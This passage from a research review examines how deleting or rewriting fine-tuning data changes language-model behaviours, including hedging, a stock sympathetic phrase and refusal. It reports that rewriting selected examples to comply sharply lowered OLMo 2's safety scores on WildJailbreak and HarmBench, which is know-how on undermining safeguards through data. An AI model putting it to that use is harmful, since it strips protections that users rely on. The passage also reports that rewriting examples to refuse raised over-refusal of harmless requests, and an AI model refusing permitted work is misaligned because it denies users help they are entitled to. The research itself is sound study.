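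Other evidence suggests that causes can be this diffuse. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) examined which examples a network needs to represent a concept in its hidden layers, and found that no small subset was critical. In the OLMo 3 study, Rosser and Lee also removed data step by step to study the model's habit of presenting both sides. The habit declined as the dataset shrank, but equally fast whether the conversations to remove were chosen by the AI judge or at random.

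Removing 10% of the data had no effect on the model's use of the phrase "your feelings are valid", and neither timing nor redundancy easily explains why. Only about 0.2% of the conversations contained anything like the phrase, and a further test suggested that the model learned it during the fine-tuning itself, so it should have been easy to filter out. The model may have inferred the phrase from a generally sympathetic style, but nobody has tested this.

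Refusal, by contrast, fell after filtering and returned when Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked conversations to the coding problems. The second result shows that the selected examples are enough to teach the behaviour. Deletion alone can miss such examples when the data contains many substitutes for them.

### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Weak results from deletion might also mean that deletion is too mild a change. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most affected whether four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, admitted that a question had no reliable answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though the scores are supposed to predict the effects of exactly those changes. Replacing the responses with ones that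 declined to answer made the models decline much more often, and replacing them with confident answers did the reverse. Both effects were considerably larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, this time choosing the examples that most supported refusal. The figures are scores on two sets of harmful requests, where 1 is safest:

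| Change to the data | WildJailbreak, chosen examples | WildJailbreak, random examples | HarmBench, chosen examples | HarmBench, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Rewrite them to refuse | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rewrite them to comply | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Without any change, the scores were 0.79 and 0.84. Rewriting examples had a large effect, but the choice of examples did not always matter. Teaching the model to comply lowered its WildJailbreak score almost as much with random examples as with chosen ones. Teaching it to refuse also made it refuse more harmless requests, lowering its score on a test of that problem from 0.52 to 0.25.

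The scores can therefore help a developer decide where to put corrected examples, even when deleting examples has no effect. They are less useful for diagnosis in that case. A rewritten response teaches the model something new, so a change in the model's behaviour doesn't show that the original response caused the problem.
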